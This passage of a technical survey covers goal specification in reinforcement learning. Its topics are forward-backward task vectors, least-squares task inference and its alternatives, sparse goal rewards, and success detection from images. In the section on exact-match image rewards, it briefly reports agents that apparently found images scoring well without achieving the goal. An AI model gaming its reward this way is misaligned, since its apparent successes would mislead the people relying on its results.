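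| Trained on | Reach a place | Direction | Noise | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 49 | 55 | 21 | 64 | 47 |
| Goals only | 66 | 7 | 24 | 8 | 26 |
| Linear only | 6 | 56 | 14 | 51 | 32 |
| Networks only | 24 | −7 | 19 | 65 | 25 |
| Goals and linear | 54 | 67 | 11 | 56 | 47 |
| Goals and networks | 52 | 5 | 20 | 59 | 34 |
| Linear and networks | 8 | 48 | 15 | 59 | 32 |

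Agents that never trained on linear functions almost entirely failed to move in a given direction, and those that never trained on goals were poor at reaching places. Training on the full mixture of reward types gave the highest average, barely above training on just goals and linear functions. The encoder can in principle represent any reward, but in practice it handles the kinds it trained on. The researchers call their mixture somewhat ad hoc.

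Most goal sets are regions that fix some variables and leave the others free, but none of the three families consists of such regions. A designer who expects such tasks could add random regions to the mixture, such as boxes around random cube positions. Frans and colleagues similarly added random functions of the ant's position or velocity, which required no change to the algorithm.

### Where the errors come from

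Di Ventura and colleagues split the loss of any method that encodes the reward function as a vector into three parts, by cause. The vector may misrepresent the reward, the networks may be inaccurate, and the method may be unable to find the best policy even with a correct vector. They calculated all three parts in a four-room maze with 104 states, which is small enough for exact answers.

With square blocks as features, successor features lost a lot by misrepresenting the reward, but this error vanished as the blocks became small enough. For universal successor features and FB, longer vectors made the networks less accurate, because they had to generalise over a larger space of tasks. FB had no separate reward error. Its main loss came from the imperfect factorisation, which shrank as the vector grew. The total error was similar for all the methods, so none of them was clearly best. (FB's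 zero for reward error is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since a reward that B can't express is still lost, and the loss shows up in the factorisation instead.)

The survey also covers a 2026 simplification, one-step FB. This method learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. The resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it has performed well in tests.

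### Goals that depend on all visits together

A fixed reward per state cannot express some aims, such as visiting every part of a goal set equally often or matching a goal density, as Conkey and Hermans did. For these aims, whether a visit is useful depends on the agent's other visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to any objective that is a smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

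Ordinary FB policies always take the highest-valued action. This is enough to maximize a reward function, because some policy without randomness is always optimal, but an agent that has to use two actions equally often needs to choose at random. The soft version of FB therefore adds a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of the vector still describes the reward, and its length, which ordinary FB ignores, sets how random the policy is. A vector of length 0 gives a completely random policy, and a length close to 1 gives a nearly deterministic one.

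These objectives have no formula for z. The method draws 1,024 vectors, predicts the visits that each vector's policy would make, and keeps the vector that scores best. An additional generative model of the agent's future states makes the predictions more accurate but requires more pre-training.

Bagatella and colleagues tested this in a simple world in which the agent's first action determines where it stays. With the generative model, both versions of FB scored 1.00 on reaching a circular goal region of radius 0.2. On spreading visits evenly, the soft version scored 0.90 and ordinary FB 0.37. On a task with a constraint, the soft version scored 0.65, though its result varied greatly between runs, and ordinary FB scored 0. On the standard rewards for the ExORL bodies, the soft version matched ordinary FB when its randomness was low. The soft version is therefore useful mainly when the agent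 should cover a goal set rather than just reach it.

### Using the reward's own parameters

If the designer knows which parts of the reward will change, she doesn't need a general encoder. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) write the reward as a function of measurable components, such as speed and energy use, and of parameters that determine how they are combined. These parameters are the task vector. The agent explores with one main reward and stores the component values at every step. During training, it recomputes about half of the rewards with other parameters, much as hindsight relabelling recomputes them with other goals.

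The method was mainly intended to improve learning of the main task, and performance on it rose by about 10% across 23 simulated tasks. Small networks showed no gain, presumably because they lacked the capacity to learn the other rewards as well. The agent could also follow changed rewards without further training. On three tasks with altered target speeds, standing heights or penalties for large actions, it scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained only on the main reward. The score fell as the requested reward moved further from the main one, because the agent had collected less relevant experience.

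Nauman and colleagues also compared their method with universal successor features and FB on ten tasks, with 500,000 steps of experience. Both did much worse, although FB normally trains on far larger datasets. An agent that has to cover only a small family of rewards can learn from less data than one that has to cover all rewards.

The same scheme could support an adjustable tolerance. If the cube's distance from the mark is a stored component, the reward can be 1 whenever that distance is at most ε, with ε as an input to the policy. The user could then tighten the goal from 4 cm to 2 cm after training. Nauman and colleagues did not try this, and success at 2 cm would depend on whether the agent had often come that close during exploration.

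### Labels on sampled states

Reward parameters go straight into the policy, and a single known goal state needs only B(g). For any other goal set, the methods in this section evaluate the membership function on sampled states and compute the vector from the answers. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this is impossible when the reward comes from a person's reactions, or from anything else that the agent can observe only by acting. They let the agent collect the labels itself. After each step, it updates a least-squares estimate of the vector:

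$$\hat z = \left(\lambda I + \sum_k \varphi(s_k)\varphi(s_k)^\top\right)^{-1} \sum_k \varphi(s_k)\, r_k$$

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable while there are few labels. If each square of the table is a feature and λ = 1, a square that gave a reward on 5 of 10 visits gets a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45. The agent then tries vectors whose policies should either earn a high reward or visit squares it knows little about. So far, the researchers have tested this only in a nine-by-nine grid.

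The agent receives only the membership function's values on a finite sample of states, no matter who collects the labels. Two goal sets that agree on every sampled state therefore get the same vector, however much they differ elsewhere.

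## Which states the specification is averaged over

A membership function returns the same value for a state however often that state occurs. But a behavioural foundation model receives the function as a task vector, which it usually computes by averaging over sampled states. Two users with the same function and the same agent can therefore get different behaviour if their samples differ. The state distribution cancels out of the result in some cases, but in others it determines where the agent goes.

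### Goals of probability zero

The distribution over states matters even when the goal is a single state. In a continuous space, an agent whose actions have random results has zero probability of reaching one exact state. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) notes that the indicator reward for that state is then almost surely zero, so every policy has the same value.

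A tolerance ε makes the probability of success positive, but often tiny. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) points out that with noise in n dimensions, this probability shrinks like εⁿ. Halving the tolerance on a cube's three coordinates makes success about 8 times rarer, and halving the tolerance on all 28 numbers of the cube task's state makes success about 270 million times rarer. In their experiments, a standard goal-conditioned algorithm without hindsight relabelling could no longer learn at six dimensions.

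The remedy is to raise the reward as the region shrinks. Suppose a push leaves a cube somewhere along a line, with a probability density of 0.05 per centimetre around the goal, and success earns 1 divided by the width of the accepted interval:

| Tolerance | Chance of success | Reward for success | Expected reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 cm | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

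The expected reward stays at 0.05, the density at the goal, but the variance grows without limit. An algorithm that relies on observing the reward would receive zeros for a very long time before receiving a very large one.

Blier and colleagues avoid the wait by calculating the reward's average effect instead of sampling it. An agent learning to reach every state has always just reached one of them, the state it is in. The algorithm learns a function m(s, g) describing how much the agent will visit g after s. For a fixed policy, the update is the one that trains a forward-backward representation, with m in place of F · B. They prove that this update has the same average effect as learning from the infinitely sparse reward, but with finite variance.

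The function m is a density relative to the data. It equals the expected discounted visits to g divided by how common g is among the recorded states. For a fixed goal, this division rescales the values of all actions equally, so, as Blier and Ollivier note, the ranking of actions stays the same.

Comparisons between goals are less reliable. Suppose the agent's visit density is 0.05 at goal A when it heads for A, and 0.04 at goal B when it heads for B. If the data have a density of 0.02 at A and 0.004 at B, the learned values are 2.5 and 10. An agent that picked the goal with the highest learned value from a set would pick B, only because its data contain fewer states like B. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) deliberately introduces this effect by dividing the reward by the share of the data near the goal, so rarer goals carry larger rewards.

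For the value of a whole goal set G under a fixed policy, the distribution cancels:

$$M^\pi(G \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \rho}\left[\mathbf{1}_G(g)\, m(s,g)\right]$$

ρ is the state distribution of the data. If a state is ten times rarer under ρ, its m is ten times larger and the average includes it a tenth as often, so the two effects cancel. If m is exact, ρ covers every state that matters, and the average is taken over all of ρ, then the membership function alone determines the value.

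Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight relabelling, the other answer to sparse rewards, is unbiased if the dynamics are deterministic and every goal is reachable from every state. With random dynamics, the bias in the lottery example can make it fail completely. When they added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there, the agent learned to choose that action every time. Their own algorithms draw the goal independently of the trajectory and don't have this bias, but they have higher variance and learn less efficiently than relabelling when the dynamics are deterministic.

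### Goal sets that the sample misses

In practice, a user can evaluate the membership function only on a finite sample. If the goal set holds a share p of the states in the data, the probability that N random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Labelled states | Goal set holds 0.1% | Goal set holds 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | under 0.001 | 0.90 |
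| 50,000 | under 0.001 | 0.61 |

If the sample contains no states from the region, every label is 0, so the task vector is 0 and the agent has no task. The shares are fractions of the recorded data, so a region that covers much of the table can still be nearly absent from the sample if the robot seldom put the cube there.

A sample can also contain goal states in the wrong proportions. The forward-backward formula averages r(s)B(s) over the distribution ρ on which B was trained. If the user draws states from another distribution ρ′, the formula gives the vector for a different reward, r(s)ρ′(s)/ρ(s). Suppose the goal set is two trays that are equally common in the training data, but the left tray is nine times as common in the labelled sample. Even an agent with a perfect factorisation would then act as if the reward for the left tray were nine times as large as for the right. Least squares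 corrects for this if the features can express the reward exactly.

If the function takes little compute to evaluate, the user can label more states, or search for goal states and average B over those alone. The result then depends on her choice of goal states instead. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to reach 50 target poses. Averaging B over the 100 recorded states nearest to the pose gave a success rate of 16%, least squares on a reward for closeness gave 14%, and using B of the target pose itself gave 50%. The nearest recorded states may not have been very near, but for a single pose an exact example clearly worked better than a function evaluated on the recorded data.

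No labelling scheme makes up for states that the agent never visited in pre-training. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) train several versions of the network F. To explore during pre-training, the agent follows the policies whose values these versions disagree on most. It needed considerably less data to learn good policies than with exploration methods that ignore the model's uncertainty.

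### When the features can't express the goal set

Suppose the sample is ample. Least squares can still go wrong, because it has to reproduce the reward as a weighted sum of the agent's features. Take three states, x = 0, 1 and 2, of which only x = 1 is a goal, and let the features be the constant 1 and x itself. The fitted reward is then a straight line. This is what least squares gives for three samples of 1,000 or so states:

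| State | Goal? | 900, 10 and 90 samples | 90, 10 and 900 samples | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | no | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.333 |
| x = 1 | yes | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.333 |
| x = 2 | no | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.333 |

An agent that maximises the fitted reward goes to x = 2 with one sample and to x = 0 with another, although the membership function is the same and neither state is a goal. If the two states appear equally often in the sample, the agent has no preference. A straight line can't be highest in the middle, so fixing this requires a new feature rather than a different sample or a better fitting method. With x² available, the reward 2x − x² is exactly 0, 1 and 0 at the three states, and least squares finds it from any sample that contains all three. The state distribution matters here only because the original features can't represent the goal set.

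Least squares can also pick a bad vector when a good one exists. In this example the features are 1, x and y:

| Position (x, y) | Samples | Goal? | Least-squares reward | The reward y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 900 | no | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 90 | no | −0.04 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | yes | 0.72 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | no | 1.28 | −1 |

The reward y − x is highest at the goal, so an agent that maximised it would succeed. But it is off by 1 on each of the 90 samples at (1, 0), which account for 90 of its total squared error of 91. The least-squares reward has a total squared error of 2.6, but it sends the agent to (3, 2), which appears once in the sample and isn't a goal.

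In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure in a trained model. They pre-trained a forward-backward agent in a ring-shaped world, on data that thinned out with distance from the centre, and gave it rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The standard vector implied smeared versions of the shapes. A vector found by another method for the same frozen networks reproduced the shapes sharply, so the networks could represent them.

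### Ranking goal states above the rest

Tu and colleagues keep the labelled sample and change what the calculation asks of it. Their starting point is a bound on how much an agent loses by maximising a fitted reward r̂ instead of the true reward r:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$$

Here ΔM is the difference between the successor measures of the two optimal policies, summed over states, and ‖Δr‖ is the largest error of the fitted reward on any state. The proof starts from the fact that the optimal policy for r̂ does at least as well under r̂ as the optimal policy for r. So if it does worse under r, the gap can come only from states that the two policies visit differently and where the two rewards differ.

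The loss is therefore zero if the fitted reward is exact, or if the agent goes to the right states despite errors in the reward. Least squares addresses only the first case, and it minimises an average error over the data, while the bound depends on the largest error anywhere. With γ = 0.98, ‖ΔM‖ can be as large as 100. In the three-state example, the fitted reward is off by 0.97 at the goal, so the bound could be as high as 97, even though no agent can lose more than 50. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it guarantees anything about a given task.

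Nobody knows the optimal policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. They split the sample into high-reward states G and low-reward states N, and minimise

$$L(z) = \log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\varphi(s)\cdot z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\varphi(s)\cdot z}$$

The exponentials give the most weight to goal states with a low fitted reward and non-goal states with a high one. Whenever L is below zero, every sampled goal state ranks above every sampled non-goal state. A second term, the *trust region*, has weight λ and penalises fitted rewards that differ from the least-squares ones. The method, called BLS, starts from the least-squares vector and makes 500 small downhill steps in about a second.

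In the four-state example, minimising L alone gives a reward that ranks the goal first, as y − x does. In the three-state example it can't, and the result still depends on the sample. With 900 copies of x = 0, 10 of x = 1 and 90 of x = 2, the copies of x = 0 outweigh those of x = 2, and the line that minimises L again rises toward x = 2.

On OGBench, they applied the method to agents with five kinds of learned features. HILP, for instance, arranges states so that the distance between two of them reflects how long the agent needs to get from one to the other. The table gives average success rates in per cent over nine sets of tasks and three random seeds, first for agents that receive the state and then for agents that receive images:

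| Features | State: least squares | State: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average rose, though some individual results fell. Success at moving a single cube went from 20% to 56% with TD-JEPA features, but dropped from 20% to 13% with ICVF features. Tu and colleagues also set λ separately for each kind of feature, using values from 0.3 to 10 for agents that receive the state, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

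The most striking result concerns the length of the vector. A longer vector should be able to express more goal sets. In one maze, with HILP features and a fixed number of labelled states, success with least squares nevertheless collapsed:

| Length of the vector | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| BLS (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

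The agents with long vectors evidently still had good policies for the task, but least squares failed to select them. This is good evidence that the calculation can be at fault, not only the features.

An indicator reward splits the sample by itself, but a graded reward needs a threshold for G. Tu and colleagues take the top 5% of sampled rewards. On 20 tasks with simulated bodies, the average gain stayed positive for every threshold from the top 1% to the top 50%, so they see no need for careful tuning. (A percentage of the sample is itself a matter of the state distribution. If a user adds many low-reward states, the same 5% reaches further down the scale.)

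They also compared the method with an agent trained to reach goal states, using HILP features for both. BLS averaged 39.1% and the goal-conditioned agent 37.7%. The goal-conditioned agent was better at moving two cubes and at a task with several kinds of objects, while BLS was better in several mazes. So a reward function can work about as well as a goal state, even on tasks made for goal states, if the agent has 10,000 labelled states to compute the vector from. The humanoid's poses are a reason not to generalise this too far.

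### Averaging over the states a policy visits

An agent's score depends on the reward in the states it will visit, and the recorded data may say little about those. Asadulaev and colleagues therefore reweight the sample. For a candidate vector z, each labelled state-action pair gets the weight

$$w_z(s,a) = \frac{\text{how often the policy for } z \text{ visits } (s,a)}{\text{how common } (s,a) \text{ is in the data}} \approx (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right] \cdot B(s,a)$$

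where the average is over starting states s₀ and the policy's actions a₀ in them. The formula needs no extra training, because a forward-backward model already contains visits divided by data frequency. If 1% of the data lies in the goal set and a policy would spend half its discounted time there, the weights in the goal set average 50, and the weighted average of the indicator reward is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The data distribution has cancelled out again.

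The ZOL method starts from the standard vector and adjusts z to raise this weighted average. Penalties keep the weights from becoming extreme and z from moving far from the standard vector. ZOL needs starting states but no new trajectories. It is also limited by its features. It computes the estimated weight from a weighted sum of them, so in the three-state example the weight could not peak in the middle either.

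The published results for ZOL disagree. In tests by Asadulaev and colleagues, ZOL raised the average success rate on OGBench from 45% to 47% and improved on the standard vector in all 16 ExORL tasks. Tu and colleagues measured 40.2% for ZOL and 40.8% for least squares on a somewhat different set of OGBench tasks. Although these averages are close, the results on some tasks differed widely. ZOL raised success from 8% to 34% on the task with several kinds of objects and lowered it from 70% to 52% in one maze. Starting BLS from ZOL's vector brought the average to 44.3%.

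The agent can also act and observe the reward in the states it visits. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to improve a least-squares vector using these observations, without changing the networks.

ReLA learns the value of what the fit left out. If the fitted reward is r̂, then

$$Q_r = Q_{\hat r} + Q_{r - \hat r}$$

and the pre-trained agent already supplies an estimate of the first part. A small extra network learns the second from new experience, and the algorithm moves z toward higher values of the sum. In the three-state example the leftover reward is 0.97 at the goal and −0.054 at x = 2, so the correction would point to the right state, although the agent would still need a policy that stops there.

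LoLA uses no extra network. It samples several vectors near the current one, runs the policy with each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, and moves the current vector toward those that produced more reward than the others. This requires resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot.

Sikchi and colleagues report gains of 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, mostly on tasks with graded rewards. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse before improving. They also trained vectors from scratch for three million steps, and maximising the true reward gave consistently better policies than maximising the fitted one. With the fitted reward, learning from new experience sometimes did worse than the original vector, and they suspect that the fitted reward was inaccurate on states unlike those in the data.

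On OGBench, however, both methods did worse than the least-squares vector they had started from. Across the five kinds of features, Tu and colleagues measured an average of 20.8% for ReLA and 27.7% for LoLA after 20 episodes per task, compared with 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS. Those tasks give reward only at the goal, so an agent that rarely gets there in 20 episodes has little to learn from, which probably explains most of the difference.

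### Choosing which states to label

ReLA and LoLA begin with a labelled sample and then ask for more rewards. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, start with no labels. Like Bagot and colleagues, they update a least-squares estimate ẑ after every step. Their method, OpTI-BFM, also tracks how uncertain the estimate is, through the matrix V = λI + Σφφᵀ, summed over the states visited so far. In each state s it picks the vector

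$$z = \arg\max_z \;\; \psi(s,z)\cdot \hat z \;+\; \beta \sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1} \psi(s,z)}$$

where ψ(s, z) are the successor features of the policy for z. The left-hand term is the reward the agent expects, and the other is a bonus for features it knows little about. The rule is *optimistic*, because it treats each policy as being as good as the rewards so far allow. If the features are squares of a table and λ = 1, a policy that stays in an unvisited square gets ten times the bonus of one that stays in a square visited 99 times. In practice the algorithm tries 128 random vectors that fit the observed rewards and keeps the best.

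Rupf and colleagues prove that over n episodes the total shortfall, compared with knowing the right vector from the start, grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the length of the vector. The average shortfall per episode thus falls like d/√n, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes that

- the agent's predictions are exact and each of its policies is optimal for its vector,
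- the reward is a weighted sum of the features, plus random noise,
- the algorithm finds the true maximum at each choice, and
- the features and the right vector have bounded length.

It also covers only a slower version, which chooses a vector once per episode. The requirement that the features express the reward excludes the cases where the state distribution does the most harm. In the three-state example, an agent that followed its estimate would go to x = 2, receive zero reward there until the slope of the fitted line changed sign, and then head for x = 0. The fitted reward would keep changing with the agent's behaviour, as does the score of a classifier trained on visited states.

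Trained networks don't meet these assumptions, but OpTI-BFM still performed well in experiments. On 12 ExORL tasks with three simulated bodies, it matched a reference vector, fitted by least squares to 50,000 labelled states, within five episodes (5,000 steps). A version of LoLA that started without labels and couldn't reset the environment learned more slowly.

Rupf and colleagues also compared sources of labelled states. They computed least-squares vectors from the first states each source visited and tested the resulting policies. States from OpTI-BFM, or from an agent trained to explore, led to better policies than states from randomly chosen policies of the same model. Because the reward function and the formula were the same throughout, the difference came from the choice of states.

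These tasks give graded rewards, though, such as for walking at a target speed, so nearly every step is informative. With a small goal set, the agent would receive zero reward until it first reached the set, and would have only the bonus to guide it there.

### Methods that need no list of states

Some methods give the policy its goal directly as input, in the form of a single goal state, a query (Vélez García and colleagues) or reward parameters (Nauman and colleagues), so they don't need to evaluate a membership function on sampled states. How well the agent handles each goal still depends on the states it encounters in training.

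Least squares, BLS and ZOL need the list of labelled states. BLS and ZOL are designed to make better use of the same labels, while ReLA and LoLA add more. Of the methods that accept an arbitrary reward function, only OpTI-BFM and a related method from Bagot and colleagues are designed to need fewer labels. How much this matters depends on what supplies the labels. A function that reads a simulator's variables can label 50,000 states in moments. A person who judges one camera image every two seconds would need almost three hours for the 5,000 steps of OpTI-BFM, and more than a day for the 50,000 states of its reference.

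The results so far suggest that much of the dependence on the state distribution comes from least squares rather than from specifying a goal set by a function. The clearest case is the maze with long vectors, where the same frozen agent went from 9% to 80%. A direct test would keep the agent and the membership function fixed and change only the labelled sample, for example by cutting the share of goal states from 10% to 0.01% or by making one group of failures ten times as common. If least squares got worse and BLS or ZOL did not, better calculation would be enough. If all three got worse even with plenty of goal states in the sample, the features would be the more likely cause, and the agent would need different features or a goal given directly to the policy.

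## Testing membership from images and setting the threshold

Computing a task vector from labelled states only works if the labels are right. A robot with a camera has to infer from the pixels whether the cube is on the mark, and will sometimes be wrong. Someone also has to decide how far from the mark the cube can be and still count as a success, or how high an image must score.

### Why pixel distance fails

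The simplest test compares the current image with a photograph of the finished task, pixel by pixel, and accepts the state if the squared differences add up to a small number. Suppose the images have 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the cube covers 25 pixels. These are invented but realistic figures for four changes to the scene:

| Change | Pixels affected | Typical difference | Squared distance | Still a success? |
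|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube leaves the mark | 50 | 0.5 | 12.5 | no |
| Room gets slightly brighter | 10,000 | 0.05 | 25 | yes |
| Camera shifts by one pixel | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | yes |
| Arm takes another pose | 1,200 | 0.5 | 300 | yes |

The failure has the smallest distance of the four, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the three successes.

A learned representation replaces the pixels with a shorter list of numbers. For a membership test, it has to keep whatever separates success from failure, here the cube's position, and discard the lighting, the camera's movements and the arm's pose. Many training methods aren't designed for this. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct the whole image, so its training favors keeping information about the arm over information about the cube.

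A policy needs more information than a membership test does. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated car to avoid any place that a user specifies with an image. It compares images using a network that keeps the car's position but drops its heading. When the controller also received only this reduced description, the car stayed safe in 50% of trials instead of 92%, because the controller can't plan a turn without knowing which way the car is facing.

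### Describing a goal by temporal distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose a representation that doesn't require anyone to list the relevant variables. It describes a goal g by how long the agent needs to get there from every state s:

$$\varphi^\vee(g) = \big(s \mapsto d^*(s,g)\big)$$

In a deterministic environment, the *temporal distance* d\*(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g. In a corridor of five rooms, the second room is represented by the distances between it and each room, (1, 0, 1, 2, 3).

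Park and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally knowing only its current state and this representation of the goal. The distances determine the value of every state, so the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable states. They also prove that two images of the same underlying state have the same representation, so a photograph taken in daylight and one taken under a lamp count as the same goal. The proof assumes that each image can come from only one underlying state and that the reward depends only on that state.

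This filters out lighting but not the arm's pose. Moving the arm takes time, so the distances to "cube on the mark, arm on the left" differ from the distances to "cube on the mark, arm on the right". An exact dual representation therefore still describes a single goal state, and someone has to specify separately that the arm doesn't matter. If the arm hides the cube, the image no longer determines a single state, and the theorem doesn't apply.

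In practice the distances are unknown. Park and colleagues train two networks, ψ and φ, so that ψ(s) · φ(g) approximates the value of reaching g from s. They then train a separate policy that receives φ(g) in place of the goal. On 13 OGBench tasks without images, this raised the average success rate of the GCIVL algorithm from 34% to 41%. When they added random noise to the goals at test time, the learned representation was also more robust than the original goals. The results with images were mixed (success rates in per cent):

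| Task | Goal image | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 66 | 78 |
| AntMaze, large | 26 | 40 |
| One cube | 53 | 58 |
| Two cubes | 9 | 9 |
| Scene with several objects | 25 | 26 |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 65 | 0 |

Across all seven tasks, the plain goal image averaged 38% and the dual representation 30%. All the learned representations that Park and colleagues tried scored 0 on the puzzles. Plain goal images also scored 0 there when the network processed the current and goal images separately before combining the results. A network that receives both images stacked together can compare them pixel by pixel, which probably makes it easier to detect which buttons differ.

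It is also unclear how much the distances contribute. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated them exactly for several mazes. In the large AntMaze, GCIVL succeeded 30% of the time with exact distances and 32% with learned ones. It also succeeded 32% of the time when each cell had a code of random numbers, which contains no distances, compared with 16% when it was given the full goal state.

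The random code may help because it is the same for every pose of the ant within a cell, so it stands for a region. Sakib and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave the agent a random code for its own cell instead of the goal's, which raised success by a further 40 percentage points. But they tested only agents that receive coordinates, and the benefit didn't carry over to manipulation tasks.

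### A boundary that moves during training

A learned temporal distance can also serve as the membership test. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) defines the distance between two states as half the average number of steps a policy takes to go from one to the other and back. A network estimates this distance, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when the estimated distance to the goal falls below a tolerance ε. When the goals were positions in a room or maze, this worked about as well as straight-line distance.

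A fixed threshold ε is difficult to set because the distance depends on the policy. If a robot covers 20 cm in 10 steps early in training and 60 cm by the end, an ε of 10 steps will end up accepting states three times as far from the goal. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues call this the *expanding ε-sphere*. They largely avoided it by letting the robot move at random for a while after each episode and learning the distance only from those movements, which don't become more skilful. They also trained the distance network on camera images of a maze, but they only inspected its estimates and didn't train an agent with them.

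### Accepting only an exact match

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) avoid choosing any distance by setting the reward to +1 if the current image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise.

They chose such a strict rule because they consider *false positives*, rewards for failure, more harmful than *false negatives*, successes that go unrewarded. An agent rewarded for a failure will keep returning to it, but one that misses some rewards can still learn from the others. To test this, they randomly flipped rewards while a simulated arm learned to reach a point. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose. An exact match can't be a false positive, as long as each image corresponds to only one state.

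Two images from a real camera are practically never identical, so the method relies on hindsight relabelling. When the new goal is the image that an action actually produced, the match is guaranteed. Lin and colleagues add two corrections:

- *Reward balancing* keeps positive and negative rewards about equally common. In 45% of training steps the new goal is the very next image, which gives a positive reward. In another 45% it is a later image from the same episode, and in the remaining 10% the original goal stays.
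- *Reward filtering* discards steps that were probably successes but have a negative reward. With γ = 0.98, reaching the goal and staying there is worth 50, while a step that falls short of the goal is worth at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48. If the network's estimate for a step with a negative reward is above 49, the algorithm skips that step.

An agent that aims for one exact image may pass through other acceptable states without stopping, but the delay is limited. Suppose the nearest acceptable state is t steps away and the agent can get from any acceptable state to any other in d steps. Lin and colleagues prove that the agent reaches an acceptable state within t + d steps. If t = 20 and d = 4, it needs at most 24 steps, 20% more than the minimum. But if every pose of the arm is acceptable, d might be 30, and the bound is 50 steps when 20 would be enough.

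With images as input, the method came almost as close to its goals as an agent whose reward used the true state, both in two simulated reaching tasks and in a task where a robot pushed a rope into a given shape. Three rewards based on learned representations failed on the rope task. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents found images that scored well without achieving the goal. On a real arm, exact matching again did about as well as the true reward, but without the two corrections it eventually diverged.

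The evidence is limited because Lin and colleagues used only two random seeds per experiment. In the reaching tasks, the goal is the arm's position, so the image contains little for the agent to ignore. If the goal were a cube on a mark, the agent would presumably also try to reproduce the arm's pose in the goal image.

### How often a positive answer is right

When success is rare, most of the images a detector accepts can be failures, even if its error rates are low. Suppose it accepts 95% of successes (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 99% of failures (its *specificity*), and that 0.1% of the images from an untrained policy show a success. In 100,000 images, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 95 of the 1,094 accepted images, or about 9%, show a success.

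The same detector becomes more trustworthy as the policy improves, at least when it answers "success":

| Images that show a success | Positive answers that are right | Negative answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 69% |

Someone who tested this detector on equal numbers of successes and failures would get the result in the 50% row and might not expect trouble. Early in training, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the detector rejected 99.99% of failures, about 90% of its positive answers would be right even when only 0.1% of images show a success. If it also missed half of the successes, 83% of its positive answers would still be right.

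Even so, an agent can learn from a detector whose positive answers are mostly wrong, because a success is still 95 times as likely as a failure to earn a reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this situation for language models that learn from graded answers. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on

$$J = \text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}$$

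Here J is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, as long as the model gives a right answer at least occasionally. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code with randomly corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

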